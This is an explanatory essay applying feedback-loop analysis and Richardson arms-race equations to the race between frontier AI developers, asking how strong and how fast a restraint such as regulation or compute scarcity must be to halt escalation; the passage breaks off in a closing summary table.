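# Restraining feedback loops in the race to build frontier AI

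## What makes a feedback loop restraining?

A restraining feedback loop is a chain of causes that starts with a competition and ends by slowing it down. Systems analysts, who study how the parts of a system affect one another over time, have methods for distinguishing these loops from ones that speed a competition up. They have applied these methods to arms races, price wars and hospital construction, and the methods also fit the race to build the most capable AI.

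The race is between frontier developers, meaning companies that train AI models at or near the most capable level of the day, and between the states behind them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI compete from the United States, and DeepSeek and Zhipu AI compete from China. The companies want customers, investment and perhaps a lead that rivals cannot close. *Winner Takes All?* (2026), a systems analysis of the race, describes a hypothesis current in the industry that one company will train a model far better than any other at writing code, use it in its own research, and then advance faster than rivals can follow. This would be a case of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable AI systems, which then help more. As of May 2026, the analysis found that no company had achieved such a lead and that a handful kept overtaking one another. The rivalry between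 states is partly military, and *Understanding Arms Races for Autonomous Military Capabilities* (Wilmes, 2024) presents a simulation model of that part. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) lists race dynamics among the conditions that make every kind of AI risk worse, because they press developers to deploy systems before testing them adequately.

### Stocks, arrows and signs

A stock is a quantity that has built up over time, and a flow is the rate at which something is added to it or removed from it. A developer's installed AI chips are a stock; deliveries are an inflow and retirements are an outflow. A causal-loop diagram leaves out most of this detail and shows which variables affect which. Arrows join the variables, and each arrow carries a sign. A plus means the two variables move in the same direction, other things being equal, as when more chips lead to more capable models.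 A minus means they move in opposite directions, as when higher chip prices lead developers to buy fewer chips. Some guides write "s" and "o" instead, for same and opposite.

Each arrow in a causal loop diagram claims that one variable affects another. In The Systems Thinker's *Fine-Tuning Your Causal Loop Diagrams*, John Sterman, who directed the System Dynamics Group at MIT, warns against drawing an arrow based only on correlation. Ice-cream sales and murders both rise in hot weather, but an arrow from ice-cream sales to murders would imply that a city could cut its murder rate by selling less ice cream. When an arrow seems to need both a positive and a negative sign, Sterman advises drawing the separate causal paths. For example, a higher price may raise or lower a firm's revenue because it raises the revenue from each unit but reduces the number of units sold.

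A chain of arrows that returns to the variable it started from forms a loop. A reinforcing loop amplifies a change in a variable, and a balancing loop counteracts it. A loop is reinforcing if it has an even number of minus signs on its arrows, including zero, and balancing if it has an odd number. The Systems Thinker's *Guidelines for Drawing Causal Loop Diagrams* (2016) compare each minus sign to a U-turn, since a driver who makes an odd number of U-turns ends up heading the opposite way. The University of Leeds' *Longer Feedback Loops* gives an example with four variables, in which a rise in A raises B, the rise in B raises C, the rise in C lowers D, and the fall in D raises A. This loop has two minus signs, so it amplifies the original rise in A.

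The rule is ordinary multiplication. Richardson, in *Loop Polarity, Loop Dominance, and the Concept of Dominant Polarity*, takes a stock x and its net inflow, written ẋ, and defines the loop's sign as the sign of the change in ẋ that follows a small increase in x. If the influence passes through two intermediate variables, a₁ and a₂, the chain rule of calculus gives

∂ẋ/∂x = (∂a₁/∂x) × (∂a₂/∂a₁) × (∂ẋ/∂a₂)

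and each negative factor flips the sign of the product. Sterman nevertheless thinks counting the less safe method, since people mislabel arrows and miscount them. He would rather imagine a small change in one variable and follow it all the way round.

Signs give only a direction, so counting minus signs can't settle how strong or how fast a restraint has to be. That has to be calculated. Loop strength is how much change a loop returns for each unit of change that enters it. If ten extra units come back as twelve, the strength is 1.2 and the disturbance grows. If they come back as five, the strength is 0.5 and the disturbance dies away, even though the loop is reinforcing. Richardson recalls that the cybernetician Ross Ashby was bothered by such a loop, which halved its own input at every step. Delay is the time between a change in a variable and the loop's effect on that variable.

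### Two developers, A and B

Escalation occurs when a rise in speed, spending or risk-taking by one rival prompts a rise by another. Systems analysts treat it as a standard pattern, which can be drawn with just three variables: A's effort, B's effort, and A's position relative to B. Four arrows connect them, forming three loops. More effort by A improves A's position (+). A's better position alarms B, so B increases its effort (+). B's effort worsens A's position (−), and a worse position makes A try harder (−).

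| Loop | Path | Minus signs | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's own | A's effort → (+) A's position → (−) A's effort | 1 | Balancing |
| B's own | B's effort → (−) A's position → (+) B's effort | 1 | Balancing |
| Combined | A's effort → (+) A's position → (+) B's effort → (−) A's position → (−) A's effort | 2 | Reinforcing |

Taken alone, A and B each behave moderately, working harder when behind and, as The Systems Thinker's *Escalation: The Dynamics of Insecurity* describes, easing off once they feel safe. Together they escalate because both are responding to the same variable, their relative position. Bellinger (2004) traces the combined path as a figure eight through that variable, in which each side's correction disturbs the other. Braun (2002), in *The System Archetypes*, adds further steps, such as each party's results and the threat it perceives, which don't change the signs of the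 loops.

The diagram leaves out the goal. Sterman points out that every balancing loop has one, and a thermostat's is a fixed temperature. In *Why Systems Surprise Us* and the next chapter of her textbook, Donella Meadows traces escalation to a goal that moves, because each actor aims for the other's level plus something more. The signs in the diagram make a spiral possible, and this wish to be ahead keeps it going. Suppose A and B each spend 100 units of effort, and every quarter each spends 10% more than the other did in the previous quarter. Both spend 110 after one quarter, 121 after two and about 259 after ten, but neither has gained on the other. If each wanted only to match the other, an increase by A from 100 to 110 would lead B to spend 110, and the increases would stop.

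A close and stable ranking of developers is therefore not evidence that the race is calm. Daniel Kim's *Escalation: The Underlying Structure of War*, in The Systems Thinker, describes two fictional companies that keep raising their promotional budgets in response to each other. Sales rise at both, so nothing looks wrong, but promotional costs rise faster and margins shrink. To see whether the AI race is escalating, an observer has to track how much effort each developer puts in.

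Kim also includes two delays in the pattern. Actions take time to produce results, and those results take time to feel threatening. A rival that notices late finds a wider gap than it would have earlier, overreacts, and so looks like the aggressor. For example, an AI developer that learns of a rival's progress only when the rival releases a model is responding to work finished some time earlier.

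This kind of escalation eventually ends, because nothing grows exponentially for ever. Meadows expects that, left alone, it ends with the collapse of one or both competitors. Braun's example starts more mildly. Two health-care organisations in the same area put up buildings to secure market share, and each new facility provokes another. Cost restrains them throughout, but construction stops only when the cost becomes prohibitive. By then, one of them may dominate the market, or may have overextended itself and failed.

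### Three tests for a restraint

A restraining loop, then, is a balancing loop that escalation sets off and that reduces escalation. The balancing loops in the table do not qualify. A's own loop corrects A's position, and it does so by raising A's effort whenever B gains. To count as a restraint on the race, a mechanism should pass three tests:

- **Trigger.** Escalation sets it off.
- **Direction.** It lowers the speed, spending or risk-taking of the rivals.
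- **Growth.** It pushes harder when escalation is greater.

A mechanism that passes the trigger and direction tests has one plus link and one minus link, which makes it a balancing loop by the counting rule. The growth test is needed because such a mechanism can still fail to keep up as the incentive to race grows. One example is a fixed fine for releasing a model without a safety evaluation. Racing leads to violations, violations lead to fines, and fines discourage racing a little. But the fine stays the same while the prize for coming first gets larger, and at some point developers will choose to pay it.

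Richardson's account of logistic growth, the S-shaped curve familiar from population studies, can be used to compare a drag that grows with effort to a constant one. Let x be the level of effort, and suppose it grows by half its own size each year while a drag of 0.005x² works against it. At x = 20, growth is 10 and drag is 2, so effort rises by 8 units a year. At x = 100, growth and drag are both 50, so effort stops rising. A constant drag of 5 would slow effort more at x = 20, limiting the rise to 5 units a year, but at x = 100 it would barely slow effort, which would rise by 45 units a year.

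Restraints can also pass the growth test for a while and then fail it. Meadows gives the example of the spruce budworm, an insect that periodically kills fir and spruce forests in North America. Over a wide range of budworm densities, the birds, spiders and wasps that eat budworms multiply faster as their prey increases. Past a certain density, the predators can't multiply any faster, and the budworm population escapes their control until it has destroyed its own food. A government office that inspects AI models could reach a similar limit. Its scrutiny may rise with the number of releases until every inspector is fully occupied, then stay flat.

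Several things slow a race without being feedback loops, including fixed limits. If a data centre's grid connection carries one gigawatt, that caps what the site can run, but the cap existed before the race began and does not tighten as the rivals speed up. It therefore does not meet the trigger and growth criteria. A fixed limit can still give rise to a loop, as in Braun's "limits to growth" pattern, where growth approaching a limit produces a slowing action that feeds back on growth. If competing developers bid up the price of electricity, and the higher price makes each of them build less, the price mechanism is the loop, and the limit on power is the condition under which it operates.

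Unlike a restraining loop, a one-off event passes. A fire at a chip factory might delay every developer's deliveries by three months, but racing did not cause the fire, and once deliveries resume it does not affect the next round. Even an event that the race did cause may leave the structure of the race unchanged. In The Systems Thinker's account of the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy stopped short of retaliation and the crisis ended, but the distrust between the two countries remained and the arms race continued.

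An outside intervention comes from someone whose reasons have nothing to do with the race. A court that orders a developer to stop training on copyrighted books may delay it by half a year, but the race did not trigger the order, since the court would have made the same one against a developer with no rivals. This category is the hardest to define precisely because it depends on what the analyst includes in the diagram. Meadows warns that the boundaries of a diagram rarely match real boundaries in the world. A licensing law looks like an outside intervention if the diagram covers only companies, but it belongs to a loop if the diagram also covers legislators who pass and tighten such laws because the race frightens them.

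Meadows sees two graceful ways out of escalation. One side can refuse to compete, or the parties can negotiate, which she describes as adding new balancing loops to the system. Signing an agreement is a one-time event, and it creates a restraining loop only if the terms constrain the parties more tightly as they speed up, for instance by requiring more frequent inspections as training runs get larger.

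### Which variable does the loop restrain?

All this assumes that the analyst has already chosen what to restrain. *Winner Takes All?* includes rivals catching up with a leader among its balancing loops, and calls it diffusion. Papers leak, employees move, and the faster the leader advances, the more there is to see and copy. A larger lead gives rivals more to copy (+), copying raises their capability (+), and their capability reduces the lead (−). The single minus sign makes the loop balancing, and someone who fears that one company will dominate would see it as a restraint.

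Copying is also part of a second loop, which runs through the leader's effort. More effort raises the leader's capability (+), which gives rivals more to copy (+) and so raises their capability (+). That shrinks the lead (−), and a smaller lead makes the leader try harder (−). The two minus signs cancel, so the loop is reinforcing. The same copying that prevents a monopoly can therefore keep the race close and effort rising.

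This is consistent with Sterman's point that tracing a change around a single loop gives the same answer from any starting point. The leader's effort is not part of the first loop, so choosing it as the variable of interest means tracing a second loop that shares some arrows with the first. Readers therefore learn little from a "balancing" label on a published diagram unless they know what the loop balances. When asking whether anything slows the AI race, the variable is escalation. Catching up fails the direction test if a narrow lead makes developers hurry, which is an empirical question.

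Conditions outside a loop can also set its sign. In Richardson's simplest example, a population x changes at the rate bx, where b is the birth rate minus the death rate. The loop produces exponential growth if b is positive and decay if b is negative, so it can't be classified without knowing b. Fear among AI developers may work similarly. Suppose developer A's tests reveal an alarming ability in a new model. A may well stop to investigate if it believes that its rival B is years behind, but it may hurry if it believes that B is about to find the same thing. Sterman's advice would be to split the arrow from alarm to effort into two, one running through fear of the system and the other through fear of the rival. Their relative weight depends on what A believes about B.

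## How strong and how fast must a restraint be to stop an escalation?

A restraining loop stops an escalation only if it is stronger than the reinforcing loop it works against and acts soon enough. Simple equations can show how strong it must be and how soon it must act. The best known come from Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist (not the Richardson who wrote on loop polarity). Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, traces them to the First World War, when Richardson began to describe the causes of war mathematically while serving in an ambulance unit.

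### Richardson's condition

Let x and y be the armament levels of two countries, or the levels of effort of two AI developers. Richardson's equations give the rate at which each level changes:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The coefficients k and l measure how strongly each side reacts to the other's level, a and b measure how strongly each side's own level holds it back, and g and h are constants. In *The Arms Race of 1909–13*, Richardson (1938) identified the three forces as fear, cost and grievances. He reasoned from motives because he had too few cases for statistics. In *Could an Arms-Race End Without Fighting?* (1951), he counted only three great arms races and admitted that treating nations as deterministic was a caricature.

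Suppose B raises its level by one unit and keeps it there. A's level rises until the extra self-restraint (a times the rise) balances the extra fear (k), so A ends up k/a units higher. B in turn responds to each extra unit from A with l/b units of its own. One trip round the loop has turned one unit into kl/ab units. This is the loop strength, and the race settles only if it is below 1, which means

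ab > kl

The full solution confirms this. Let X and Y be the distances of x and y from equilibrium, the pair of levels at which neither side changes. The constants g and h then drop out, leaving dX/dt = kY − aX and dY/dt = lX − bY. Solutions are sums of terms in e^(λt), where

λ² + (a + b)λ + (ab − kl) = 0

*Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*, a set of lecture notes, shows that both values of λ are real. Their sum is −(a + b), which is negative, and their product is ab − kl. If ab is larger than kl, both values are negative and any disturbance dies away. If ab is smaller, one value is positive and the disturbance grows.

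For example, suppose k = l = 0.5 per year, g = h = 10, and both rivals start at a level of 20.

| | a = b = 0.7 | a = b = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| ab compared with kl | 0.49 > 0.25 | 0.16 < 0.25 |
| Loop strength, kl/ab | 0.51 | 1.56 |
| Each side's level after 5 years | 39 | 98 |
| After 10 years | 46 | 226 |
| After 20 years | 49 | 787 |

With the stronger self-restraint, both rivals level off at 50, while with the weaker one they end up doubling about every seven years. Richardson estimated k − a at about 0.73 a year from European defence budgets before 1914, which is far into the unstable range, though Smith finds limited support for the model in later data.

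The stability condition does not include the constants g and h, so a fixed fine like the one discussed earlier, which lowers g and h but leaves a unchanged, cannot make an unstable race stable. Suppose a fixed fine of 15 lowers g and h from 10 to −5 in the unstable example. The race then has an equilibrium at 50, which acts as a tipping point. Two rivals that start at 40 wind down, but two that start at 60 reach 77 after ten years and 124 after twenty, so the fine works only if it takes effect while both are still below 50.

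The same feature of the equations means that two sides who are content and have no aggressive intent (negative g and h) can still race if each reacts strongly enough to the other's arms. Richardson therefore suspected that people often mistake defensiveness for aggression. In AI, friendly declarations between developers would change g and h, but the race would remain unstable unless the developers also reacted less to each other's progress or felt more restraint as their own effort grew.

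How much restraint is enough also depends on what the rivals react to. In the equations above, A reacts to B's level. Richardson tried another version in which A reacts to the difference between the two levels:

dx/dt = K(y − x) − ax + g

Collecting the terms in x gives Ky − (K + a)x + g. If L is B's coefficient, the stability condition becomes (K + a)(L + b) > KL, which always holds. This agrees with the earlier example, in which developers who only want to match each other stop escalating. Richardson thought this version was inadequate by itself because arms races do happen.

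The instability can return if each side wants to be ahead. If each aims for a level 10% above the other's, the first term becomes K(1.1y − x), and the stability condition for two identical rivals becomes a > 0.1K. With K = 0.5, self-restraint only has to exceed 0.05, compared with 0.5 when each side reacts to the other's full level. An estimate of how strongly developers react to one another is therefore of little use unless we also know whether they react to the gap or the level.

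The coefficient a is also ambiguous. Smith gives three readings: fatigue from the cost of arms, the speed at which a country adjusts towards its desired level, and bureaucratic inertia. The equation is the same under all three. A policy that makes racing more expensive raises a in the first sense, but a high estimate of a could equally come from a developer that reaches its spending targets quickly.

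### A restraint that has to build up

Self-restraint in Richardson's model is proportional to the current level, so it is at full strength from the start. But regulation takes time to build, because agencies must hire staff and legislators must pass laws. A 2026 project at AI Safety Camp, a part-time research programme, made a small simulation of a restraint that builds up gradually. In it, capacity feeds its own growth, and a limiter grows in response to the gap between the two. Capacity grows exponentially if the gap adds to the limiter more slowly than to capacity, grows linearly if the two rates are equal, and levels off if the limiter's rate is higher.

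One pair of equations that reproduces these results is

dC/dt = r(C − L)

dL/dt = c(C − L)

where C is capacity and L is the limiter. Subtracting the second equation from the first shows that the gap, C − L, changes at the rate (r − c)(C − L). If c is below r, the gap grows exponentially and capacity grows with it. If the rates are equal, the gap never changes, so capacity rises by the same amount each month. If c is above r, the gap closes and capacity stops rising.

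Suppose C starts at 100, L starts at 0 and r is 0.10 a month.

| Limiter rate c, per month | C after 12 months | After 24 months | After 60 months | Eventual behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no limiter) | 332 | 1,102 | 40,343 | Exponential |
| 0.05 | 264 | 564 | 3,917 | Exponential |
| 0.10 | 220 | 340 | 700 | Linear |
| 0.20 | 170 | 191 | 200 | Levels off at 200 |

The shape of the outcome in these equations depends on how c compares with r, and the starting gap sets the scale. The project reports the same division in its simulation. The scale may matter most to anyone worried about a particular level of capability. When c exceeds r, capacity levels off at its starting value plus r/(c − r) times the starting gap. With c at 0.11, only just above r, it levels off at 1,100, eleven times the starting value. If systems become dangerous at a capacity of 300, c has to exceed 0.15 to keep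 capacity below that level.

The rate c summarises a long chain of events. Someone has to notice a harm, the public has to care, politicians have to respond, and an agency has to enforce the result. The project's participants found that pressure is lost at every step. If five steps each pass on 80% of the pressure, about a third of the original pressure reaches the end, and a restraint that looked twice as strong as necessary is too weak. The participants also point out that a step can amplify the pressure. For instance, public anger after an accident may be out of proportion to the accident.

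Another weakness of the levelling-off result is that it assumes the limiter never wears out. Laws lapse, budgets shrink and developers learn to work around rules. Suppose 1% of the limiter disappears each month, so that dL/dt = c(C − L) − 0.01L. With r = 0.10 and c = 0.20, capacity no longer levels off. It ends up doubling about every 82 months, compared with every seven months without a limiter. In these equations, any steady rate of decay, however small, has this effect, because the limiter can hold its level only while capacity exceeds it, and that gap keeps capacity growing.

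Some restraints weaken faster than others. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) models attackers and defenders in finance who both improve with AI. In the model, detection becomes less effective as attackers improve, so defenders have to keep rebuilding it, whereas removing a dangerous function from a system protects against attackers however skilled they are. The parameters are illustrative and the subject is cyberattack, so the parallel with AI development is loose. Still, it suggests asking how much work it would take to keep any proposed restraint on AI development at full strength.

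### How late can it arrive?

Both models let a restraint respond to the present state of the race. In practice, governments and rivals respond to what they last learned. Let x now stand for how far the race is above the level that a restraint aims for. This excess grows at rate r if nothing opposes it. The restraint removes it at rate c, but it works from the excess as it stood τ months ago:

dx/dt = rx(t) − cx(t − τ)

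Any c above r would stop the escalation if there were no delay, but with a delay c can also be too large. A strong restraint keeps pushing after the excess has disappeared and drives the race below the target. It then eases off too late, so the race overshoots again. If c is high enough, each swing is bigger than the last.

The highest workable c is the one that produces swings of constant size. Substituting the steady swing x = cos ωt into the equation gives two conditions, r = c cos ωτ and ω = c sin ωτ. Dividing the second by the first and rearranging gives

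tan(ωτ)/(ωτ) = 1/(rτ)

Between 0 and 90 degrees, the tangent of an angle is larger than the angle in radians. The left side is therefore greater than 1, so the equation has a solution in that range only if rτ is less than 1. As rτ rises towards 1, the highest workable c falls towards the lowest, which is r. Once rτ reaches 1, no value of c gives stability. This is a standard result for delay equations of this form.

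Suppose AI capability doubles every four months. Then the growth rate r is ln 2 divided by 4, or about 0.173 a month, and the longest tolerable delay is 1/r, or about 5.8 months.

| Delay in months | Values of c that stop the growth, per month |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 to 1.46 |
| 3 | 0.17 to 0.42 |
| 5 | 0.17 to 0.21 |
| 6 | None |

Unopposed, the race would grow by a factor of about 2.7 during the maximum delay and by a factor of eight during a delay of a year. The maximum delay is 1.44 times the doubling time, so it would be about ten months for a seven-month doubling time and about seventeen months for a one-year doubling time.

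The six-month figure assumes steady exponential growth and a restraint that is always proportional to the excess, so it shouldn't be read as a deadline for legislators. It also depends on what is measured, because spending, computing power and performance on long tasks may double at different rates, and each rate gives a different limit.

The illustration does show how the parts of a delay add up. Deployment lag, the time between a developer having a capability internally and outsiders being able to see it, uses up part of the same six months as deliberation and enforcement. If developers keep a new model inside the company for three months, a government that learns of it on release has less than three months left to understand it, decide what to do and put the decision into effect. Earlier disclosure would shorten the total delay even if the government worked no faster.

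A fast restraint can also give a slower one time to take effect. Suppose rising chip prices immediately halve the growth rate, so that capability doubles every eight months instead of every four. The tolerable delay for any further restraint then doubles to about eleven and a half months. Higher prices alone would not stop the race, but they might allow enough time for a law that would otherwise have come too late.

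Faria and Martynyuk (2026), in *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries*, put a delay into Richardson's equations. In their basic version every response arrives τ late, including each side's response to its own level. They prove that the race settles only if ab > kl and the delay is shorter than

τ₋ = π/(4(ab − kl)) × [(a + b) − √((a + b)² − 4(ab − kl))]

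In the stable example above, where k = l = 0.5 and a = b = 0.7, the delay limit is 1.31 years, or about sixteen months. Hill had earlier calculated a limit three times as long, nearly four years in this case, which Faria and Martynyuk corrected. For identical rivals, their formula simplifies to π/(2(a + k)), so stronger self-restraint shortens the limit. Doubling a and b to 1.4 cuts it to about ten months.

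Faria and Martynyuk conclude that beyond a certain reaction time peace is impossible even if both sides want it, but their theorem supports this only when self-restraint is also delayed. If each side learns late about its rival but feels its own costs immediately, the condition ab > kl is enough for the race to settle, however long the delay. In their nonlinear version, the two sides can also cycle around the equilibrium without breaking away from it. For AI, it therefore matters which response is slow, because in these equations late self-restraint harms stability more than late news about a rival.

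### Thresholds, foresight and additional rivals

These equations are all linear, so a restraint responds in proportion to any excess, however small or large. But real restraints often have thresholds. A law that covers only training runs above a certain size does nothing until a developer reaches that size, possibly at full speed. Other restraints have ceilings, as when an inspection office can do no more because all its staff are busy. If a restraint can remove at most 10 units a month and r is 0.173, it can't stop an excess above about 58 units from growing, because growth then adds more than 10 units a month.

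Crossing a threshold can also change the effect of a given level of arms. Intriligator and Brito (1984), in *Can Arms Races Lead to the Outbreak of War?*, modelled a missile war between two nuclear powers. Their model can be pictured as a map with one country's missiles along each axis. In some regions, both countries could retaliate so heavily that neither wants to attack, while in others at least one has reason to strike. An arms race can therefore lead to peace by moving the countries into a region of mutual deterrence, and disarmament can lead to war by moving them out of one. Critics who changed the assumptions found that arms races rarely led to stable peace in their versions, and that disarming to moderate levels did not make war more likely.

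The regions on this map show something different from Richardson's inequality, which is a condition for armament levels to stop rising. Smith warns against confusing this kind of stability with strategic stability. A race between AI developers could be stable in Richardson's sense but settle at a level where the systems are already dangerous, and anyone relying on the inequality alone would miss the danger.

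Smith quotes Richardson's description of his equations as "what people would do if they did not stop to think". People who do think may respond to a restraint before it exists. A developer that expects a licensing law next year might slow down now to avoid wasting money on a model it can't release, which would shorten the effective delay. It might equally rush to release the model before the law takes effect, and then announcing the restraint would speed up the race.

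More rivals make the race harder to restrain. Smith notes that three countries can be unstable together even if each pair would be stable alone. Take three identical developers with k = 0.5 and a = 0.7, the values that allowed two rivals to settle. If each reacts to the combined effort of the other two, fear contributes 2 × 0.5 = 1.0 against a self-restraint of 0.7, and all three escalate. Five such developers would need an a above 2.0. Britain reacted to its rivals' combined strength before the First World War, when it aimed for a fleet as large as the next two navies together. If each developer reacts only to its strongest rival, an a of 0.7 is enough for any number of developers.

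The equations also treat k, l, a and b as fixed, although developers may choose how to react after considering what rivals will do. Smith reports that Richardson-type equations can be derived from such calculations. But he also cites Brito and Intriligator's argument that the model breaks down when military technology brings increasing returns, so that each addition to a side's strength is worth more than the last. There may then be a high and a low equilibrium, and arms control might move the rivals from one to the other. Recursive self-improvement would be a case of increasing returns. If it shortened the doubling time from four months to two, the longest tolerable delay in the illustration would fall from 5.8 months to 2.9, and a restraint designed for the earlier pace would arrive too late.

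## What do published loop diagrams of the AI race show?

Analysts have published several maps of the AI race in 2026, and most of them concern who will win it. Only *Systems dynamics model for pausing AI* is mainly about slowing AI down. It is the write-up of the AI Safety Camp project that produced the capacity-and-limiter simulation. The others cover whether a company or a bloc of countries will pull away from its rivals, when AI research becomes self-reinforcing, and how states compete for chips and power.

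Peer-reviewed system-dynamics work on AI competition is hard to find. These diagrams come from an online forum, a course website, a think tank and two preprints. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) comes closest to the standard system-dynamics method. Clancy and Naugle describe their model of rivalry between states as the first of its kind. It is a diagram without numbers, which they plan to turn into a simulation.

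Earlier formal models of the race mostly used evolutionary game theory, in which more successful strategies spread through a population. In *To regulate or not* (2019), teams race through a fixed number of development steps and can go faster by skipping safety precautions, at the risk of a setback that wipes out their gains. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) extends a model of this type to networks of unequal competitors, and identifies only a few earlier formal studies. These models can show when skipping precautions benefits a team, but they leave out most of what a loop diagram contains, such as chip supply, public opinion and lobbying.

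### Regulation as the restraint

The AI Safety Camp participants arranged their model in three layers called reality, perception and response. Reality contains the technical and market forces that drive AI development. These forces feed into perception, which contains present harms and expected future ones. Perception feeds into response, where activists, industry and a worried public shape regulation, which in turn affects reality.

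The main restraining loop runs through all three layers. Rising capability harms society and makes AI harder to control (+), and both increase public grievance (+). Grievance leads to regulation (+), which limits further capability (−).

Two reinforcing loops work against the grievance loop. In one, better AI provides better research tools and attracts investment, which produce still better AI. In the other, faster development makes the economy more dependent on AI (+), this dependence funds lobbying (+), lobbying weakens regulation (−), and weaker regulation allows faster development (−). Escalation therefore strengthens both the restraint and its opponents, so the grievance loop passes the growth test only if public pressure outgrows industry influence. The participants list several ways industry can gain influence easily, such as making voluntary commitments so that binding rules look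 unnecessary, or redefining "safety" to mean only low-stakes problems.

The model represents rivalry mainly as talk of strategic competition, which reaches politicians and crowds out talk of safety. Its core loops treat capability as a single variable, with no separate developers, so they can't show what happens if a law slows one developer and its rival speeds up.

The participants also draw a balancing loop through safety research. More capable AI gives safety researchers better tools and more advanced systems to study, which helps them keep AI under control. But this loop counteracts danger without slowing development, so it fails the direction test. A developer that feels more in control might even go faster.

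Because pressure weakens between a harm and a law, the participants favour anything that shortens the path. They suggest that transparency bills such as the AI Risk Evaluation Act might matter more than their light requirements imply, if they help governments respond sooner to later incidents. The simulation can't test this well because it averages incidents into a smooth rate, which leaves out the visible scandals that the participants think could break industry's hold on regulators.

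### Keeping one company from winning

The diagram in *Winner Takes All?* has 17 variables and 24 signed arrows, but no variable for safety, accidents or regulation. Its four reinforcing loops all raise a developer's capability. Better models write better code for the developer's engineers, and may eventually run experiments without them. Better models also attract customers. Their payments buy chips, and their use of the models generates training data that rivals can't see.

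Four balancing loops oppose these. The last column applies the tests of trigger, direction and growth.

| Balancing loop | Path | Does it restrain the race? |
|---|---|---|
| Compute constraint | Capability → (+) demand for chips and power → (+) scarcity → (−) capability | It slows developers, but may raise their spending |
| Evaluation bottleneck | Capability → (+) complexity → (+) difficulty of evaluation → (−) capability | Only if developers wait for reliable results |
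| Diffusion | Capability → (+) visibility → (+) copying → (−) capability | No; it narrows the lead |
| Running costs | Capability → (+) cost per use → (−) users → (+) data → (+) capability | It slows sellers of expensive models and helps their cheaper rivals |

The compute constraint is the strongest candidate for a restraining loop. Compute becomes scarcer as developers demand more of it, and the scarcity slows all of them, so the loop passes all three tests if the concern is speed. If the concern is spending, scarcity may make things worse by starting a bidding war. *Winner Takes All?* also notes that scarcity constrains a rich developer less than a poor one, and cites Google's commitment of up to $40 billion to Anthropic.

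The evaluation bottleneck is a more doubtful restraint. A developer that can't tell whether its new model is better may waste effort on changes that don't help, which slows real progress. But it may also release the model anyway. In that case, difficult evaluation increases risk-taking, which the diagram has no variable for.

The diagram defines capability as the quality of a frontier model, but according to the note on the diffusion loop's minus sign, copying erodes the leader's "relative advantage". A rival's copying does not make the leader's model any worse, so the arrow is correct only if the variable is how far the leader is ahead of its rivals.

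Running costs also affect the leader's advantage. When customers switch to a cheaper model that is good enough, the leader loses revenue and data, but the company selling the cheaper model gains them and can use them to build its next model.

The companion page, *Eight AI Forces* (2026), says the four balancing loops "hold the system in oligopoly". The race is itself an oligopoly whose members keep overtaking one another, so preserving the oligopoly does not necessarily slow the race. Two of the loops might slow it, and the other two mainly help to explain why nobody has won.

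### A lead between blocs

In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report from the think tank RAND, Sytsma (2026) studies a similar question about two blocs of countries competing over artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task a person can. The report examines when an early lead fades and when it grows until the follower can no longer catch up.

The model consists of equations for the gaps between the blocs. Let T be the leader's advantage in the quality of its technology, and D its advantage in how widely its economy uses AI. If hardware is plentiful and the initial head start is over, Sytsma's equations can be written as

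dT/dt = βD − pT

dD/dt = ρT − qD

Here β measures how much wider use improves the technology, through learning and data, and ρ measures how much better technology widens use. The rates p and q measure how fast each gap closes by itself, for instance because the follower copies. If p and q are positive, the lead fades only if

pq > βρ

This condition has the same form as Richardson's condition for an arms race to settle, but his variables were the efforts of two rivals, and T and D are two parts of one lead. If p is negative, a technological lead increases its own growth, as in recursive self-improvement, and the gap widens whatever the other values are.

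Scarce hardware changes the condition, because a bloc can't use more AI than its chips can run. The lead then fades only if p(s − μ) > βμ, where s is the rate at which a hardware lead closes by itself and μ is how strongly extra income adds to that lead. One of Sytsma's scenarios has p = q = s = 0.15, β = 0.2, ρ = 0.4 and μ = 0.05. With plentiful hardware, pq is 0.0225 and βρ is 0.08, so the lead would widen. With scarce hardware, p(s − μ) is 0.015 and βμ is 0.010, so the lead fades. If μ doubles to 0.1, p(s − μ) falls to 0.0075 and βμ rises to 0.020, so the lead widens again. Whether a shortage holds a leader back or protects it therefore depends on how readily the leader can turn income into chips.

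Every variable in the model is a difference between the blocs, so none of them measures how fast the race is going. The gaps can be the same whether both blocs move quickly or both pause. Sytsma also assumes that AGI works reliably, with no misuse or loss of control, which removes several reasons a bloc might have to slow down.

### When sharing speeds everyone up

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, examines recursive self-improvement. Epidemiologists use a reproduction number to tell whether each infection leads to more than one other, and Burtsev defines a similar number for improvements in AI:

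R = χa/σ

The gain a is how much a small improvement in AI raises later research productivity. A fraction χ of that gain survives testing, integration and deployment, and σ is how quickly further progress gets harder. Improvements grow from one development cycle to the next if R is above 1 and die away if it is below 1.

The restraint in this model is the increasing difficulty of research. In one scenario, a is 3, χ starts at 0.5 and σ starts at 2, so R starts at 0.75. As AI takes over more of the research process, χ rises and R peaks at about 1.06. The difficulty of research then grows faster than χ, and R falls back to about 0.75 by the time the system reaches the level that Burtsev labels AGI. The loop passes the growth test within a given approach to AI, but a breakthrough that opens up new research directions would weaken the loop.

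The formula for R does not include spending. In Burtsev's basic model, adding researchers and chips speeds up progress but does not change whether progress amplifies itself. A cap on spending would therefore slow development without changing R.

Surprisingly, progress can amplify itself across several developers even when it would die away at each of them alone. Suppose an improvement worth 1 at either of two identical laboratories leads to later improvements worth 0.7 at the same laboratory and 0.4 at the other. Each laboratory alone has a reproduction number of 0.7, so its successive improvements shrink. When the effects on both laboratories are counted, the reproduction number is 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1, and the improvements grow.

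Burtsev simulated this with three laboratories. When they shared freely, the first reached AGI after 9.75 years, compared with 10.4 years when they were mostly closed, even though the open group put in 20% less effort. Going from AGI to much more capable systems then took 2.8 years in the open group and 6.1 in the closed one. These figures are illustrative, but the mechanism is directly relevant to the diffusion loop in *Winner Takes All?* because copying may speed up the whole field even if no developer tries harder, and secrecy may slow it down.

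### Which restraints recur?

| Restraint | Where it appears |
|---|---|
| Limits on chips, power and other resources | *Winner Takes All?*, Sytsma, Burtsev, Clancy and Naugle |
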